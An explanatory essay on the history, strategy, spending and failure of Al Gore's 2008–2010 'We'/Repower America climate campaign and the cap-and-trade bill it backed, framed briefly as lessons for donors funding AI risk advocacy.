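# Al Gore's $300 million "We" campaign and its lessons for donors to AI risk campaigns

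## Gore's theory of public pressure and the climate bill it was meant to pass

The We campaign was an American advertising and recruitment drive on climate change. The Alliance for Climate Protection, a nonprofit that former Vice President Al Gore founded in 2006, launched it in spring 2008 with a promised budget of $300 million over three years. The Alliance hoped to sign up ten million supporters who would press elected officials for laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in June 2009, but the Senate's Democratic majority leader gave up on it in July 2010 because it lacked the votes to pass.

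The episode is relevant to donors who now fund public campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, because Gore's donors made a similar bet that spending money to raise public concern would lead to legislation.

### Laws before light bulbs

By 2008 Gore was better known for his work on climate change than for losing the 2000 presidential election. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* had won an Oscar, he had shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, and he had trained about 2,000 people to give his slideshow. He did not think this was enough. CBS News' *Al Gore's New Campaign*, the *60 Minutes* report in which he introduced the "We" campaign, said that about 70 percent of Americans believed global warming was a big problem, but that Americans ranked it near the bottom of a list of 25 concerns. In political science terms, the issue had support but low salience, meaning that people agreed with Gore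 but gave the issue little weight compared with others.

Gore thought politicians responded to public pressure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gore Starts $300-Million Advocacy Campaign* (2008) quotes him as saying that officials in both parties were "going to be timid" until the public felt more urgency. In a statement the National Wildlife Federation published that July, he said, "When politicians hear the American people calling loud and clear for change, they'll listen." He believed that the necessary technologies already existed and that elected leaders lacked the political will.

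Asking people to live more greenly was therefore the lesser task, since an efficient light bulb lowers only one household's electricity use and a law can bind every power plant in the country. Gore told reporters at the launch that changing light bulbs was important, but "it's much more important to change the laws." Grist, an online environmental magazine, reported the remark and his reasoning that solving the crisis required action in Washington.

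The argument depends on several steps, any of which can fail. The money has to buy enough advertising for people to notice. The advertising has to make people who already agree care more. Those people then have to make themselves heard by the officials whose votes are in doubt, and the officials have to worry more about losing them than about losing whoever is on the other side. In public, Gore focused on the early steps and mostly just expressed confidence about the last one.

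Cathy Zoi, the Alliance's chief executive, put numbers on the theory when she spoke to a group of bloggers, Grist's among them. She said about 18 percent of Americans opposed climate action on ideological grounds, 9 or 10 percent were already activists, and around 35 percent were taking small steps but had a shaky understanding of the problem. She called the rest, a little over a third, "fearful and confused." The Alliance wanted 70 percent of the public to understand that the problem was urgent and solvable, and to make it one of their top three voting issues. If the 18 percent were out of reach, the Alliance would have to win over about six in seven of the remaining Americans. Getting them to make climate a top-three voting issue would also be much harder than getting them to agree with a pollster's statement.

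Zoi had some reason for optimism because she had led a similar effort in Australia that Grist credited with helping to bring about the country's recent change of government. She said public understanding there had risen faster than the organisers expected, so they could turn to policy in time for the election, but she did not know whether the same would happen in the United States. The comparison was weaker than it looked because the aim in Australia was to win an election, whereas both 2008 US presidential nominees came to favour the Alliance's main policy before the vote.

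Zoi said the Alliance would inform the public first and push for policy later, and it did not begin by asking for a particular bill. The policies she named were a mandatory cap on carbon, more money for renewable energy, and a halt to new coal plants that did not capture their emissions. An organiser similarly told CBS News for *Gore Launches $300 Million Campaign* that a new Congress and a new president would act only with "the American people demanding change."

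The Columbia Journalism Review's *Gore Wants You* complained that most reporters had repeated the press release without asking whether any past campaign was comparable or how the $300 million would be divided. It also cited a recent study in which people who knew more about global warming were more apathetic about it. If that finding held generally, a campaign could teach people about global warming without producing any public pressure.

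### Why one campaign

Gore also had an argument for pooling the effort, based on how environmental groups raise money. In *Clear Vision for the Next Decade of Public Debate*, a study of the climate fight, the communication scholar Nisbet (2011) cites an estimate of more than 6,500 national and 20,000 local environmental organisations as of 2003. Almost all the large national ones got 60 to 90 percent of their revenue from direct contributions, so each had good reason to put climate change into its own appeals.

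In 2007 Gore spoke about this to the Green Group, a forum for the heads of the main environmental organisations. The journalist Eric Pooley reported his remarks in *The Climate War* (2010), and Nisbet quotes them. Gore said that the groups all struggled continually for funding, and that as the issue became more prominent, they used it more in their appeals. That was "fine in a way," but the message got "chewed up" and ended up "not feeding the growth of a truly mass movement." People who received many of these appeals might well learn little from them except that the organisations wanted money.

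One large campaign with one message was supposed to fix that. Nisbet relays Pooley's account that Gore wanted to use the tools of mass persuasion that had worked so well for the oil industry to pass a climate bill. Larry Schweiger of the National Wildlife Federation, describing the early plans to Grist, compared the Alliance to the United Way, the American charity that collects donations centrally and distributes them to local causes. He expected more than 60 percent of the money to go to national and local media and the rest to grassroots groups and institutions that were educating the public.

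Pooling also has drawbacks. The Alliance was itself another organisation seeking large gifts, and a person close to the project told Grist that it was approaching George Soros, Ted Turner and several Silicon Valley billionaires. A single campaign puts most of the money behind one set of messages and one founder. If either is a poor choice, fewer other efforts are under way to make up for it.

### How cap and trade works

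The legislation that followed centred on the mandatory cap that Zoi mentioned, through a system called cap and trade. The government sets a legal limit on total emissions for the year, issues permits for that amount, and requires each company to hold a permit for every ton it emits. Companies may buy and sell the permits.

An invented example shows what the trading is for. Two power companies, Northern and Southern, each emit 100 tons of carbon dioxide a year. Congress caps their combined emissions at 160 tons, and the government gives each company 80 free permits. Northern can cut its emissions for $20 a ton. Southern's plants are harder to change, so its cuts would cost $60 a ton.

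Without trading, each company must cut 20 tons. Northern spends $400 and Southern spends $1,200, which makes $1,600 in all. With trading, Northern cuts 40 tons instead, at a cost of $800. It now emits 60 tons, has 20 permits to spare, and sells them to Southern for, say, $40 each. Southern pays $800 and goes on emitting 100 tons. Northern has its $800 back, Southern has saved $400, and total emissions are 160 tons, exactly as the law requires. The actual work of cutting has cost $800, half of what it cost before. (Any permit price between $20 and $60 leaves both companies better off than they would be without trading.)

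How the government hands out permits is a separate and very political question. Suppose it had given Southern 100 permits and Northern 60. Northern would still make the whole 40-ton cut, because it can do so more cheaply, but it would now bear the full $800 cost and Southern would pay nothing. Emissions would be the same. Legislators can therefore shift the cost between companies or regions without loosening the cap, which gives them a lot to bargain with and gives companies a strong reason to join the bargaining from the start.

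In later years the government issues fewer permits, so burning carbon becomes steadily more expensive. The idea came from economists. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013), a Harvard political scientist's study of why the effort failed, explains that it had also gained some support from large corporations and Republicans. Its supporters thought a market method had the best chance of winning votes from both parties.

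In 2009 the House took up the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its two sponsors. It would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The cap would have covered power plants, manufacturers, refineries and other sources. A separate provision would have required states to meet 20 percent of their electricity demand from renewable sources by 2020, with energy savings counting for up to a quarter of that. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the bill would cost the average household between $80 and $111 a year, as the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, or EESI (2009), reported just after the vote. Opponents, however, told the public that the caps would destroy jobs and shrink family incomes.

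### Sixty votes, two tax categories and a coalition of companies

A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills by refusing to let debate end, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that most of their colleagues support. Supporters of the climate bill needed some Republicans to reach 60 because, as Skocpol points out, Democrats from states that had coal or oil industries, or that got most of their electricity from coal, were hard to win over to any cap on carbon.

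This made Gore's theory, which was about the public at large, a poor fit for the Senate. A rise in national concern does little to help a bill if it happens in states whose senators already support the bill. The theory required pressure on perhaps a dozen or two senators in particular states, and a national advertising campaign reaches those states only by reaching all the others too.

Tax law also shaped what the Alliance could do, because it began as a 501(c)(3) organisation, the category of most American charities. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, which makes large sums easier to raise, but the law limits its lobbying. Nisbet gives the usual ceilings as $1 million a year for direct lobbying and $250,000 a year for rallying the public around specific legislation. "General education" falls outside those limits, so a charity may buy as many advertisements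 as it can afford saying that climate change is urgent and that the country should act. By Nisbet's account, it may even argue for a mandatory cap in general terms. Advertisements that ask viewers to call a senator about a specific bill count toward the $250,000 limit.

The $250,000 ceiling is a quarter of one percent of the $100 million a year that the campaign hoped to spend. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without such ceilings, but its donors get no deduction. The Alliance later added one, the Climate Protection Action Fund. The difference in tax treatment encourages donors to fund broad persuasion, which Gore's theory already favoured, because deductible money goes to it most easily. The last step, in which constituents press a legislator about a vote, has to be funded with money that is harder to raise.

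One attraction of the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) was that companies can spend unlimited amounts on lobbying. A handful of environmental groups and large corporations launched the coalition in 2007 to agree on a cap-and-trade plan and lobby for it together. By 2009 its members included six environmental organisations, among them the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, and 26 companies, including General Electric, Duke Energy, Ford, Shell and BP. The members hired professional mediators, the Meridian Institute, to run the negotiations.

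USCAP had a different theory of how laws pass. Its leaders thought that if the companies with the most to lose agreed on terms with environmentalists, Congress would have a deal ready to adopt. Gore's campaign was meant to build public demand for a bill. The two approaches were compatible, and for a time it seemed that they might reinforce each other.

### From the launch to July 2010

Gore introduced the We campaign on television on 30 March 2008, and the advertisements started that Wednesday. He said donors had already given or committed more than half the money. In July he made a more specific demand, challenging the country to produce all of its electricity from renewable and other carbon-free sources within ten years. Fisher (2008) heard the speech in Washington and reported in *Gore*, written for the ocean conservation group Oceana, that Gore called the goal "achievable, affordable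 and transformative."

Both presidential nominees, Democrat Barack Obama and Republican John McCain, supported a version of cap and trade. McCain had repeatedly co-sponsored Senate bills to control carbon, and environmentalists expected him to help with a deal whether he won or lost. But that autumn's financial crisis made jobs and economic recovery the public's top priorities, and environmental concerns dropped down the list just as the Alliance was trying to move them up.

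On 15 January 2009, days before Obama took office, USCAP published its negotiated blueprint for a cap-and-trade system. Obama named climate and energy legislation as one of his main reforms in his first budget message, alongside health care and education. The House passed the bill 219 to 212 after months of bargaining. Skocpol dates the vote to 29 June, but the Clerk of the House lists it under 26 June, as roll call 477, and shows no further recorded vote until 7 July.

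The bill narrowly passed the House. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 211 Democrats and 8 Republicans in favor, and 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans against. The bill would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. The same proportion of the Senate would have been 51 votes, nine short of the 60 needed to end debate.

During the summer recess, protesters from the conservative Tea Party movement confronted Democratic members of Congress at local meetings about both health care and Waxman-Markey, and opponents paid for advertising aimed at senators. Successive attempts at a Senate compromise failed in late 2009 and early 2010. McCain and other Republicans whom environmentalists had considered allies gradually withdrew their support. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the majority leader, concluded that no version of cap and trade could come near 60 votes and dropped it. (Nisbet puts the failure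 in August.) By the end, no Republican senator would support any form of cap and trade.

Many participants blame the bill's failure on the recession or on Obama's decision to put health care first. Both probably mattered, and Nisbet lists them among the likely causes. Skocpol finds these explanations less satisfying, partly because they conflict, since the first implies that nobody should have tried in 2009 and the second that the bill could have passed if the president had pushed harder. She also compares the climate effort with the health care campaign, which got its law through the same Congress in the same bad economy.

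The remaining four explanations bear more directly on what Gore's donors were paying for. Many environmental leaders said afterwards that they lost because fossil fuel companies and their conservative allies outspent them. Or advertising of this kind may be too weak to change how much people care about an issue, whatever the budget. Nisbet argues that Gore was a harmful messenger because his long record as a Democratic partisan helped divide the public along party lines. Skocpol argues that reformers put their effort into insider bargains and media advertising and never built the organised local pressure that could have swayed senators.

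## What the campaign put on air and asked people to do

All four explanations depend partly on what the Alliance showed the public, which changed considerably between 2008 and 2010. The campaign began with a call for national unity. In the first advertisement, "Anthem," the actor William H. Macy told viewers, "We didn't wait for someone else to storm the beaches of Normandy," and made the same point about civil rights. He then asked them to join the campaign on its website.

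The Alliance had hired the Martin Agency of Richmond, Virginia, famous for Geico car insurance's gecko and caveman commercials. CBS News reported that the advertisements would run on *American Idol* and other programmes that reached people who did not watch the news. *Gore Launches Ambitious Advocacy Campaign on Climate*, a *Washington Post* report (Eilperin, 2008), listed *American Idol* on the first day's schedule, but also two breakfast news shows and two CNN programmes. The choice of magazines, which included *People*, *Men's Health*, *Ebony* and *Family Fun*, went further beyond the usual audience for politics.

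Cathy Zoi especially hoped to reach what advertisers call "influencers," who talk to far more people in their communities than most people do. The Alliance also recruited partners with large memberships, including the Girl Scouts, the United Steelworkers and the Audubon Society, so that people would hear about the campaign while volunteering with their children or attending a religious service.

The Alliance told visitors to its website that the campaign was about "stimulating a cultural shift around this issue," not about "supporting a particular bill or resolution." The text survives as an exhibit to Judicial Watch's *Complaint against Rep. Nancy Pelosi and the Alliance for Climate Protection* (2008), discussed below. The Alliance planned to start with a message of unity, repeat it with people from opposing political camps, and only then discuss specific solutions.

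People joined by giving an email address. An online Action Center then offered them small tasks, such as asking banks to consider the climate before financing new coal plants, or urging news organisations to question candidates about the environment. Supporters could also copy the advertisements onto their own blogs. *Gore's 'We' Campaign to Pack Digital Wallop*, a report in the online marketing publication ClickZ, described a large programme of display and search advertising. Someone who searched for "Al Gore" would see the line "Stand with Al Gore," although an organiser had told CBS News that the campaign would not focus heavily on him.

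Some of the online support brought in very little money. A Facebook cause that named the Alliance as one of its two beneficiaries had 1.8 million members and had raised $23,000, a little over one cent per member. The Alliance also had little control over who used its name on Facebook. ClickZ found as many as five Facebook groups and causes with names similar to the campaign's, and the administrator of one had emailed its members to promote an unrelated group.

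### Making the Pelosi-Gingrich advertisement

For the next advertisements, the Martin Agency paired people who disagreed about nearly everything and sat them together on a couch. The first pair was Pat Robertson, a conservative Christian broadcaster, and Al Sharpton, a liberal civil rights activist, on the boardwalk at Virginia Beach. The second was Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a Republican who had been Speaker in the 1990s.

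Much more detail survives about the second pair because their advertisement led to a case at the Federal Election Commission, the agency that enforces campaign finance law. The Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* (2009) gives this sequence for 2008:

- **February:** The Martin Agency buys blocks of national television time and magazine space. Nobody has yet written a script for any of the pairs.
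- **11 February:** Gore telephones Pelosi and Gingrich, and Pelosi agrees to take part.
- **27 February:** The agency emails a first script to Pelosi's leadership office.
- **24 to 31 March:** The agency sends scripts to both speakers. Pelosi's staff ask for "more substance about the issue."
- **1 and 2 April:** The agency makes the changes and both speakers approve the result.
- **3 April:** The agency films the advertisement.
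- **17 to 30 April:** The advertisement runs nationally, in rotation with Robertson and Sharpton.
- **6 May:** It runs again, on the night of two Democratic presidential primaries.

The Alliance told the Commission that it bought only national airtime and did not target particular states or markets. The agency decided later which advertisement would fill each slot, so the Alliance had committed itself to a national audience before it knew what the advertisements would say.

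In the finished script, Pelosi introduces herself as a lifelong Democrat and Gingrich introduces himself as a lifelong Republican. Pelosi says, "We don't always see eye-to-eye, do we, Newt?" An earlier draft had him call her Nancy in return, but her spokesman removed it. Gingrich agrees that the country must act on climate change, Pelosi asks for cleaner energy, and Gingrich says that innovation will follow if "enough of us demand action from our leaders." Pelosi then sends viewers to the website.

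The script did not name any bill or mention that the Senate was due to vote that June on the Climate Security Act, a cap-and-trade bill. The Center for Effective Government's *Grassroots Lobbying Campaign on Climate Bill Runs into FEC Rules* described the advertisement as timed to coincide with the vote, but the Commission's file offers little support for this. The agency bought the airtime in February, and the Alliance said it had not chosen broadcast dates when Pelosi agreed.

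The television version cost $888,544 and the print version $251,352, for a total of $1,139,896. The Commission's lawyers said this was 9.6 percent of television and print spending in that phase of the campaign, which would make the whole phase about $11.9 million. But 9.6 seems to be the simple average of two other percentages in the file, 12.7 for television and 6.4 for print. Applying those separately gives about $7 million for television and $3.9 million for print, or $10.9 million. Either total is about 4 percent of the promised $300 million.

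Evan Tracey, whose firm monitored political advertising, counted about 300 airings of this advertisement, almost all of them on the three cable news channels, where advertising is cheap. If his count was complete, each airing cost about $3,000, including a share of the production costs. The advertisement mostly reached people who already followed the news. On 6 May this was deliberate, because the Alliance wanted to reach what it called "political junkies" watching the primary results.

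### The election-law complaint

Pelosi faced a Democratic primary of her own in San Francisco on 3 June. The Alliance was legally a corporation, and corporations could not contribute to candidates for Congress. An advertisement can count as a contribution if the group paying for it coordinates with a candidate. As the rules applied here, that required three things:

1. Someone other than the candidate or her party paid for the advertisement.
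2. It clearly identified her and appeared in her district within 90 days of her primary.
3. She agreed to a suggestion that the group make it, or had a material part in decisions about it.

An ad could break the rule even if nobody intended to help Pelosi win. The Alliance reported itself to the Commission on 27 May 2008, said that any violation had been inadvertent, and asked to settle the matter. Three days later the Commission received a complaint from Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group. In *Response to Complaint*, the Alliance's lawyer, McNamara (2008), wrote that both speakers had appeared in their official capacities and that nobody had discussed Pelosi's candidacy. He added that it was hard to imagine Gingrich appearing in anything meant to help her campaign.

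In March 2009 the Commission's lawyers advised it to find "reason to believe" that the Alliance had made an illegal contribution and that Pelosi had accepted it. Such a finding allows an investigation to begin but does not establish that anyone broke the law. The national airtime was part of the problem because it included San Francisco, where the advertisement first ran 47 days before the primary. If the Alliance had bought airtime only in other parts of the country, the second condition would not have applied.

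The commissioners rejected the advice and dismissed the case by a vote of 5–0, with a sixth commissioner recused (Harris, 2009, *Certification*). The Commission's documents give four dates for the decision, from 15 April to 6 May 2009. In *Statement of Reasons*, the five who voted (Walther, Petersen and colleagues, 2009) explained that even if the advertisement met all three conditions, pursuing it would not be a sensible use of limited resources. They accepted that the Alliance had picked the two speakers as an unlikely pair who would draw attention to a policy issue. The Commission therefore never ruled on whether the advertisement was lawful.

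Three of the five, Petersen, Hunter and McGahn, went further in a separate *Statement of Reasons* (2009), calling any violation "at most" technical. They pointed out that the rules exempted appeals for charitable donations, so the same advertisement would have been allowed if Pelosi had ended it by asking viewers to donate. They found this "somewhat incongruous" and suggested that the Commission might consider changing the rule.

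### Clean electricity in ten years

Gore's speech in July 2008 gave the campaign a much more concrete demand. During the Olympics the next month, the Alliance ran an advertisement called "Switch," in which Americans of all backgrounds turned on a 25-foot light switch. Macy, narrating again, told viewers that the answer was to power the country with "100 percent clean electricity within ten years." Supporters could sign a petition for the same goal. *We Need to Switch to 100% Clean, Renewable Energy*, a post on the California politics blog Calitics, reproduced the campaign's announcement.

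Other advertisements showed solar plants, or people building a wind turbine together. Time noted approvingly that they contained "nary a polar bear". The Alliance was trying to persuade people that the problem had a solution, and it left warnings of catastrophe to Gore's film.

The new goal was easier to explain than cap and trade, but it was a different policy. Gore had told Eilperin at the launch that he wanted a national cap on carbon emissions and a new global treaty within three years. A cap could cover factories and refineries, while the new goal covered only electricity. Anyone who took the petition literally would have found the 20 percent renewable standard in Waxman-Markey very modest.

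That autumn the Alliance also began to attack the oil industry. A new 30-second advertisement, "Repower America," opened with wind and solar power and then accused oil companies of spending "hundreds of millions of dollars to block clean energy." It ended by parodying candidates' commercials: "We're the American people and we approve this message."

The Alliance wanted to show the advertisement on ABC's *20/20* on 26 September, in a slot that cost between $85,000 and $100,000. ABC turned it down that morning, according to the Alliance's account in the Christian Science Monitor's *Why won't ABC air that clean-energy ad?*. The network cited its policy on controversial advertising. In a separate message to the campaign, it objected to a roughly one-second image of the Capitol and asked for a replacement. Columbia Journalism Review's *ABC Declines Renewable Power Ad* (2008) found it hard to see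 how a different picture would make the advertisement less controversial. A campaign spokeswoman said that CNN, MSNBC and CBS had all run it.

Zoi emailed supporters after a presidential debate to complain that ABC had shown a Chevron advertisement that night. Grist reported that she directed them to a form letter they could send to the television network. By 10 October, 186,297 people had sent one. The Alliance could evidently get many people to send a message quickly when it gave them a grievance and a recipient.

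### The advertisements against "clean coal"

In December 2008 the Alliance joined four other groups (the League of Conservation Voters, the National Wildlife Federation, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC)) in a separate campaign called the Reality Coalition. It challenged the phrase "clean coal," which the coal industry had been promoting in commercials. The coalition argued that no commercial coal plant in the United States captured its carbon dioxide emissions, so nobody could yet call coal clean.

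The groups hired Crispin Porter + Bogusky, the agency behind the "Truth" anti-smoking advertisements. Their first print advertisement showed a door labelled "Clean Coal Facility Entrance" in front of an empty field, according to NRDC's *"Reality" Coalition Launches Campaign Debunking "Clean Coal" Myth* (2008). In February 2009 the film directors Joel and Ethan Coen made a television spot about an air freshener called Clean Coal. A cheerful salesman promotes it while a family sprays what looks like coal dust around and coughs. KQED's *No Country for "Clean Coal?"* (2009) quotes his line that the product "harnesses the awesome power of the word 'clean.'"

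Grist reported that the groups were spending several million dollars on this effort. The advertisements invited people to learn more on a website. The coalition itself wanted the coal industry to commit to capturing its emissions and opposed new coal plants until then, but the launch announcement did not mention a bill.

Mocking coal was also awkward for NRDC at the time, because its partners in USCAP included Duke Energy, a large coal-burning utility, and their joint blueprint was six weeks away.

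### The move into congressional districts

The Alliance changed its approach substantially in 2009. Zoi left to join the Obama administration, and Maggie Fox replaced her in March. Fox came from America Votes, a coalition that coordinates voter turnout efforts in swing states. She brought in people from election campaigns, including Steve Hildebrand, who had been Obama's deputy national campaign director, and Brian Rogers, a former McCain spokesman. The Alliance moved its headquarters from California to Washington. Its main campaign took the name Repower America, which Grist (2009) dates to November 2008.

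The Alliance's paid staff grew from 20 at the start of the year to 120 by late May, and it planned to reach 250 within months. It hired 16 state directors and 55 regional organisers to work across 28 states. They concentrated on the districts of undecided House members in the Midwest and South. Steve Bouchard, the campaign manager, said, "We know we can't win this through just paid media." Fox said the annual budget had not changed, but the Alliance now divided it between advertising and field staff instead of spending most of it on advertising.

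Organisers had daily targets for phone calls, letters to newspapers and press events. They asked supporters to gather people in a room, explain why a climate bill was important, and give everyone a job, such as running a phone bank or contacting local groups. Gore's separate training organisation, The Climate Project, had about 1,200 American volunteers who presented versions of his slideshow. It now gave them a revised version and asked them to also push for legislation.

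The Alliance had also settled on a bill, Waxman-Markey. Fox told Grist that the message was "Bold climate action this year," which for the moment meant supporting that bill, even if it was less attractive than she or Gore might have liked. Organisers discouraged volunteers from arguing about how deep the emissions cuts should be.

The first test was a vote in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In the weeks before it, activists sent 20,000 letters to 960 newspapers, and the Alliance held more than 30 town hall meetings in committee members' districts. The Alliance also used television ads to urge 14 undecided members to support Waxman-Markey. The committee approved the bill on 21 May, and 10 of the 14 voted for it.

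Grist took this as a sign that the approach was working. It may have been, but House leaders were bargaining with undecided members at the same time, and there was no comparison group of similar members whom the Alliance had not targeted. Some of the ten may have intended to vote for the bill anyway. The episode does show that the Alliance could run advertisements about a specific vote when it wanted to. It had taken more than a year to do so, and the tax rules on lobbying gave it one reason to wait.

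National advertising continued alongside the local work. One national cable ad showed a blue-collar worker asking Congress to take on the "big oil boys." In another, quoted in InsideClimate News' *Repower America Ad Asks, 'What Are We Waiting For?'*, a farmer complained about buying oil from dictators and burning it "in ways that kill God's green earth." Jobs, foreign oil and religion had become more prominent, perhaps because unemployment was rising and the undecided members of Congress were mostly from conservative or industrial districts.

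### Pressing the Senate

After the House passed the bill in June, the Alliance kept its organisers working. Volunteers made more than 12,000 stops during a door-to-door weekend, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Org Goes Door-to-Door For Clean Energy Education* (2009). They talked mainly about clean energy jobs and the environmental benefits. By late September, activists had sent 250,000 letters to members of Congress over a few months and had delivered about 50,000 to senators in one week.

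The Alliance's lobbying arm, the Climate Protection Action Fund, also joined a coalition called Clean Energy Works. Environmental Defense Fund's *Clean Energy Works* (2009) lists unions, religious organisations and a group for hunters as members, as well as environmentalists. The coalition had a broader set of messengers than the Alliance alone, although the list does not show how many members did much work.

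In January 2010 the Action Fund parked trucks with large video screens outside senators' offices in Missouri, Ohio, Virginia, Indiana and Maine. The screens showed messages that constituents had recorded for an online collection called the Repower Wall, which then held more than 52,000 videos from around the country. In many of the messages, people made New Year's resolutions to insulate their homes or share more car journeys, and asked their senators to do their part by passing a law. In its announcement, Repower America (2010) called for "comprehensive clean energy and climate legislation" early that year.

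This was close to what Gore's theory required, since voters were addressing their own senators in states the campaign considered important. But the request had become vague again. The Senate had not agreed on its own version of Waxman-Markey, the House bill, and a senator could praise clean energy without committing to a cap on carbon.

In April the Action Fund brought forty local leaders to Washington to meet their senators and again ask for comprehensive legislation that year. They included the mayor of Hamtramck, Michigan, a Franciscan nun from Pennsylvania and the head of a Florida solar company. Repower America also turned some of the recorded messages into television advertisements, with constituents in the role Pelosi and Gingrich had played two years earlier. Reid gave up on cap and trade in July, and in 2011 the Alliance became part of the Climate Reality Project.

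## Was the campaign outspent, and how much of the $300 million was spent?

Bill McKibben of the climate group 350.org was among the environmental leaders who blamed the defeat on their opponents' money, complaining of "the guys with money who pull the strings." He meant the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which spends more on lobbying than any other American organisation, and Charles and David Koch, the billionaire owners of an oil and gas company. In the study, Nisbet quotes McKibben and tests this explanation against tax returns and annual reports.

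The figures for 2009, the year the House passed Waxman-Markey, give McKibben a good deal of support. Five opposing organisations spent $167 million on advertising, including $71 million by the Chamber, $57 million by the American Petroleum Institute and $31 million by the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity (the "coal coalition"). The Alliance, the Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and the Sierra Club spent $47.7 million between them. The energy and natural resources industries also spent $419 million on lobbying and employed 2,340 lobbyists, while environmental organisations spent $22 million and employed 460.

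Tax law made the imbalance worse. Trade associations such as the Chamber belong to a third tax category, 501(c)(6), and may spend without limit on lobbying and on rallying the public for or against a bill. Nisbet estimates that opponents spent $259 million on climate and energy in 2009 and that environmental groups spent $394 million. But about 85 percent of the opponents' money, roughly $222 million, came from organisations without lobbying limits, compared with 19 percent of the environmentalists', or roughly $74 million. Opponents therefore had about three times as much money that they could legally spend on urging people to call a senator about the bill, and they needed only 41 senators to block it.

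This is a strong case, but it depends on how much of the opponents' money went to fighting the bill. It also leaves out how far the Alliance fell short of its own plans.

### What the Alliance raised and spent

Nisbet took the 2008 figures from tax records and got the Alliance's 2009 figures from the organisation itself. The table includes the Alliance's lobbying arm, the Action Fund.

| | Raised | Spent |
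|---|---|---|
| Alliance, 2008 | $88.3 million | $66.8 million |
| Action Fund, 2008 | not given | $0.15 million |
| Alliance, 2009 | $16.0 million | $40.6 million |
| Action Fund, 2009 | $11.1 million | $7.2 million |
| Both, two years | about $115 million | about $115 million |

At $100 million a year, the two organisations should have spent about $200 million by the end of 2009. They spent a little under 60 percent of that.

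The Alliance spent $34 million on advertising in 2009, which Nisbet compares with the publicised goal of $100 million a year. That comparison is a bit harsh, because the $300 million was also meant to pay for recruitment and grassroots work. Larry Schweiger's early estimate of the media share implies a plan to spend at least $60 million a year on advertising, and the Alliance spent a little over half of that.

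In 2009, the year the campaign moved into congressional districts, the Alliance and the Action Fund still devoted about 71 percent of their spending to advertising. The remaining $14 million or so covered everything else, including the new field staff.

Spending in 2010, the third year, is uncertain because Nisbet published before that year's accounts were available, and ProPublica's *The Alliance For Climate Protection*, a database page on the organisation's tax filings, lists the 2010 return without any figures. The Alliance almost certainly did not reach $300 million. It would have had to spend another $185 million in 2010, more than twice what it raised in 2008, and it had already used up nearly all of its 2008 surplus. ProPublica's figures for 2011 imply that it began that year with net assets of only about $6.7 million. As an illustration, if the Alliance and the Action Fund spent as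 much in 2010 as in 2009, the three-year total was about $163 million, or 54 percent of the promised $300 million. The real total could be much higher or lower.

Skocpol gives a higher figure, writing that the Alliance was "funded at about $80-$100 million annually." This fits 2008, when the Alliance raised $88 million, but not 2009, when the two organisations raised $27 million and spent $48 million. The top of her range matches the announced annual budget.

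Nisbet's numbers are better because they separate the two years and distinguish money raised from money spent. Nisbet's revenue total is also very close to the $87.4 million in donations and grants that BuzzFeed News' *Al Gore's Incredible Shrinking Climate Change Footprint* reports for 2008. However, the 2009 figures rely partly on the Alliance's own statements.

### Why the donations fell

By 2011 donations and grants were down to $17.6 million, a fifth of the 2008 level. The financial crisis is an obvious possible cause. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Obama and the Environment in Need of a Climate Shift* reports that large foundations' environmental grants fell from $1.917 billion in 2008 to $1.4 billion in 2009. (It calls this a 37 percent drop, but those figures give 27 percent.) The environmental share of the foundations' giving also fell, from 7.6 percent to 6.3 percent.

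The Alliance did much worse than that, with its income, including the Action Fund's, falling by 69 percent in the same year. Rich donors were still giving to other climate groups. The Environmental Defense Fund received a multi-year gift of $48.5 million in 2009 from a donor it did not name, three times what the Alliance itself raised that year. ClimateWorks, a new foundation that several older ones had set up to pool their climate giving, took in $60 million. Gore had wanted one large campaign to end the competition for donors, but donors kept dividing their money among different groups.

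Bookkeeping may explain some of the fall. American charities generally record a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year the donor makes it, so the 2008 total could include money that was due later. This would make income look unusually high in 2008 and unusually low in 2009.

It does not explain the overall shortfall, however. Gore announced over $150 million in gifts and commitments at the launch, but the two organisations took in only $115 million in 2008 and 2009 combined. Some of the rest may have arrived before 2008, some may have been due in 2010, and some donors may not have paid.

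Donors also became disillusioned. BuzzFeed News found that many of the best-known ones had drifted away, and one said she now considered the group's original vision "very naïve." She said this after the climate bill had failed, so her comment better explains the low donations in 2011 than the collapse in 2009, when the House had just passed the bill.

### The cost of 2.5 million supporters

By the end of 2009 the Alliance had signed up 2.5 million people, a quarter of its target of ten million. $115 million works out to $46 per supporter. At that rate, the full $300 million would have signed up about 6.5 million people, well short of the target.

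The figure is only a rough ceiling on the cost of recruitment, because it counts all of the Alliance's spending as spending on sign-ups. Advertisements could change the views of people who never visited the website, and organisers spent much of their time on letters and meetings. A proper estimate would count only the money spent to bring in supporters, but nobody has published that amount.

Even the ceiling holds only if none of the 2.5 million would have joined without the spending. Gore was famous and his film had a large audience, so some people would probably have signed up anyway. If half of the 2.5 million would have, each additional supporter cost up to $92.

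It is also unclear what the Alliance got for its $46 per member. Nisbet puts "members" in quotation marks, since these were people who had agreed to receive news and alerts. Activists sent Congress 250,000 letters over a few months in 2009, or one for every ten names on the final list, and some people presumably wrote more than once.

### How the coal industry used Gore's number

The announcement of $300 million helped Gore's opponents raise money. Nisbet, citing Eric Pooley's book, reports that the coal coalition used Gore's presumed $100 million a year to persuade its own members to give more. Those members, mainly coal, railroad and electricity companies, could afford to, and a cap on carbon threatened many of them directly.

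In 2009 the coalition of coal companies and their customers spent $47.4 million, roughly matching the $47.8 million spent by Gore's whole operation, the Alliance and the Action Fund together. That excludes spending by oil companies, the Chamber and other opponents. The coalition had raised money to oppose a campaign of $100 million a year, but Gore's groups spent less than half that.

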